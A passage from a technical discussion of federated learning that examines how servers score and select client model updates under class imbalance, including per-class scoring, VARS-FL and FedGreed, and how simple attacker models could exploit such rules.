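The result also gives little evidence about attacks, because almost any weights can work among honest clients, whereas a defence must rank clients correctly. On labels unrelated to what the models have learned, confident models have high losses, and a model that gives every class the same probability may well have the lowest. Inverse-loss weights would then favour an all-zero attacker.

*VARS-FL* (2026), a method for choosing which clients take part in training, likewise found that the class mix of the validation set mattered little. Using a set with equally many examples of each class changed the final validation loss by only 0.005, over three runs with 100 clients. The paper attributes this to its score, which is the loss before a client's update minus the loss after it, but that explanation is incomplete. All clients in a round start from the same global model, so the loss before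 the update is the same for each of them and cannot affect their order. The subtraction helps only when the server compares scores from different rounds, because it removes the general fall in the loss.

Neither study tested a server whose data lacks a class that only a few clients hold. In the earlier example where the scoring data had no 7s, both rules excluded every client that held them. Small random imbalances, like those in the table, are much less dangerous than a missing class because they leave most classes represented.

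A server with examples of every class could also score the classes separately and keep the few best models for each one. The client that holds most of the 7s would then pass if its model did well on 7s, whatever its overall accuracy. These scores are noisier because each is based on fewer images. With 1,000 images, an overall accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, but with 100 images per class the standard error is 4.6 points. Attackers can also exploit the rule, because a model that answers "7" to every image has perfect accuracy on 7s. An honest client that holds only 7s may send the same kind of model, so the server cannot tell the two apart from their individual scores. A better check is to test whether adding the model improves the averaged model, as FedGreed does, because a useful model should raise accuracy on 7s without destroying accuracy on the other classes.

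In a network without a server, none of these methods supplies examples of the classes a client lacks. A client with only four of the ten digits can apply the median, clustering or FedGreed to its own data, but all three will favour neighbours whose models help with those four digits. FedGreed would usually start with the client's own model and might stop there, because what a neighbour's model has learned about the other six digits cannot lower the loss on data that contains none of them.
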